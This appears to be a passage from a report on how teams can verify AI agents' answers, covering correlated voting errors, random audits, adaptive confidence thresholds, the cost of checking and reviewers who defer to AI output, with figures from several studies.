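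Shared errors can make a unanimous vote less reliable than a close one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine agents that vote on an answer. In one version, each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases something such as an outdated web page misleads them all, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, a unanimous vote is wrong about 24% of the time and a five-to-four vote about 21%, because most unanimous errors come from the misleading cases.

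Suppose the vote is then replaced by a verifier that errs 2% of the time in both misleading and ordinary cases. This cuts the chance of error by about 22 percentage points on unanimous votes and 19 on close ones, so a team that can make only a few checks should use them on unanimous votes. If the misleading page always causes the verifier to err too, checking a unanimous vote slightly raises the chance of error. A team should therefore look for a check that uses different evidence, such as the official text of a statute, which can correct an answer that two models both based on a repealed version.

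### Random audits of confident answers

A team that checks only the answers the agent is least confident about never learns how often the confident answers are wrong. If a firm had checked only the citations with a confidence below 0.8 in Alrajeh's test, it would have found 8 of the 90 fabrications and could easily have concluded that fabrication was rare.

Auditing a random sample of an agent's confident answers gives a team a rough but useful estimate of how many are wrong. Suppose the agent gives 700 confident answers and the team checks a random 10% of them. If 14 of those 70 are wrong, the team can estimate that about 20% of the 700, or 140 answers, are wrong. With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

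Auditing answers that seem reliable can be worthwhile, even though the checking rule counts it as a loss. In the earlier example, each check in a domain with 95% accuracy loses 1 on average, so 100 audits lose 100. But if the audits reveal that accuracy is really 40%, each later check gains 43 on average, and checking three more answers makes up for the loss.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with a self-adjusting confidence threshold. An expert reviews every decision below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. The aim is to let at most a share α of the agent's errors escape review. An error found by a random audit raises the threshold, so the expert reviews more, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If α and γ are both 0.1, the upward step is 80 times as large as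 the downward one, partly because each error found by a random audit represents ten.

The method doesn't require the agent to be calibrated. If *n* is the expected number of errors the agent makes and η sets the size of the steps, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\,\text{share of errors that escape review} - \alpha\,\right| \le \frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

When η and γ are both 0.1, the guarantee comes within 5 percentage points of the target after 400 errors. An agent that is right 40% of the time makes 400 errors in about 670 answers, while one that is right 95% of the time takes 8,000 answers. The guarantee therefore becomes useful sooner in domains where the agent is wrong more often.

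The guarantee covers all the decisions together, so a firm should run the method separately in each domain. If an agent makes 900 errors in familiar law and 100 in unfamiliar law, a firm that pools the two could miss every error in unfamiliar law and still meet a target of missing at most 10% of errors overall.

Gibbs and colleagues tested versions of the method on screening harmful requests, annotating interviews and labelling data. The share of errors that went undetected was generally close to the target, though sometimes a little above it. They did not test it on legal or architectural tasks, and they assume that the expert is always right and that every audit costs the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for architecture, where experts disagree and some outcomes take months to appear.

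### The cost of checking

Some critics argue that checking an agent's work can take more effort than doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) claims, without measurements, that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. Automated checks can also be slow and expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) found that adding one multiplied the cost by up to 53 and the waiting time by up to 29.

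*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) helps show when the critics are right. In its model, a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. If the agent is right 40% of the time and the worker catches 80% of its errors, the worker redoes 48% of the tasks. Even if using the agent otherwise takes no effort, delegating saves effort only if checking an answer takes less than 52% of the effort of doing the task by hand. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the worker redoes 4% of the tasks, and the limit on checking effort rises to 96%. The objection is therefore strongest in the domains where checking matters most. If the agent is usually wrong about a country's law and its answers take a long time to check, the firm should ask a local lawyer instead.

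*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the objection. In a randomised trial, 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met California's legal requirements. Some worked unaided, while others saw recommendations from a GPT-4.1 system that quoted the relevant passages. The students with recommendations were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate. They gained most when they had to find a particular fact in a long file, such as the balance owed, because a quotation is much quicker to check than to find. The gains weren't statistically significant for tracing who had owned a debt, which took more reasoning.

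An employee may also skip a check that would benefit the firm. Huang and colleagues show that this can be rational when the employee bears less of the loss. Suppose a wrong deposit deadline costs the firm 100 but the employee only 10. The check reduces the employee's expected loss by 4.8 but takes effort worth 5, so the employee skips it, even though the firm would have gained 43. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this temptation will grow, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

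### Units smaller than a domain

A domain may be too broad for a single checking policy. In the default-judgment study, the system's accuracy ranged from 87% on the date of the last payment to 98% on whether the file contained a valid sworn declaration. With *L* at 100 and *d* at 0.8, a check prevents a loss of 10.4 on the payment date and 1.6 on the declaration. If a check costs 5, a reviewer should check the first and skip the second, even though both belong to the same legal task. An average accuracy for the whole task would not show this difference, though the study didn't set out to test whether domains are too broad.

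Some errors within a domain are also more serious than others. Lei and colleagues rated how serious an error would be on each of 15,000 questions by having language models compare the consequences, and people reviewed a selection. They then scored 20 models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers and refusals reflected these ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and scored 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly but scored 0.82, largely because it refused far more of the questions that had no good answer.

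Dividing a domain into smaller categories leaves fewer labelled cases in each, so a team can't measure accuracy separately for every kind of question. It could start with one error rate for the whole domain and add a separate rate for a type of claim once it has audited enough of them. It can often judge from the start how serious an error in a particular claim would be. For example, a lawyer knows without an audit that a missed deadline is worse than a wrong page number.

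### Reviewers who defer to the agent

People often accept an agent's wrong answer even when their job is to check it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions that a system had passed to people because its confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted those wrong answers more than half the time.

Expertise provides some protection against AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people without tutoring experience judged teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. Some would have been wrong without the labels too, but people who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often.

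IBM Think reports an experiment in which access to AI made people much less willing to admit ignorance. Participants answered obscure film questions that the researchers had chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. People declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. Small penalties for errors made people more cautious but didn't remove the effect. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and it provides little evidence about AI advice that is usually right.

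Deference was much rarer in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams in which AI advice led teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose above 10% when several AI systems gave the same wrong answer, which makes correlated errors more dangerous. The law students in the default-judgment trial also caught most of the system's mistakes, perhaps because they could compare each recommendation with the quoted passage.

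Deference lowers *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, in the checking rule. If *d* falls from 80% to 30%, checking a claim with 90% accuracy prevents a loss of 3 instead of 8 and is no longer worth its cost of 5. Deference also makes random audits overstate the agent's accuracy when auditors accept wrong answers. Auditors can reduce this risk by working out their own answer before they see the agent's, though this takes longer.

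A team can measure *d* by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as citing a neighbouring article of the right statute, because reviewers would catch an absurd citation more often. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual, which would make the team overestimate how many real errors they catch.
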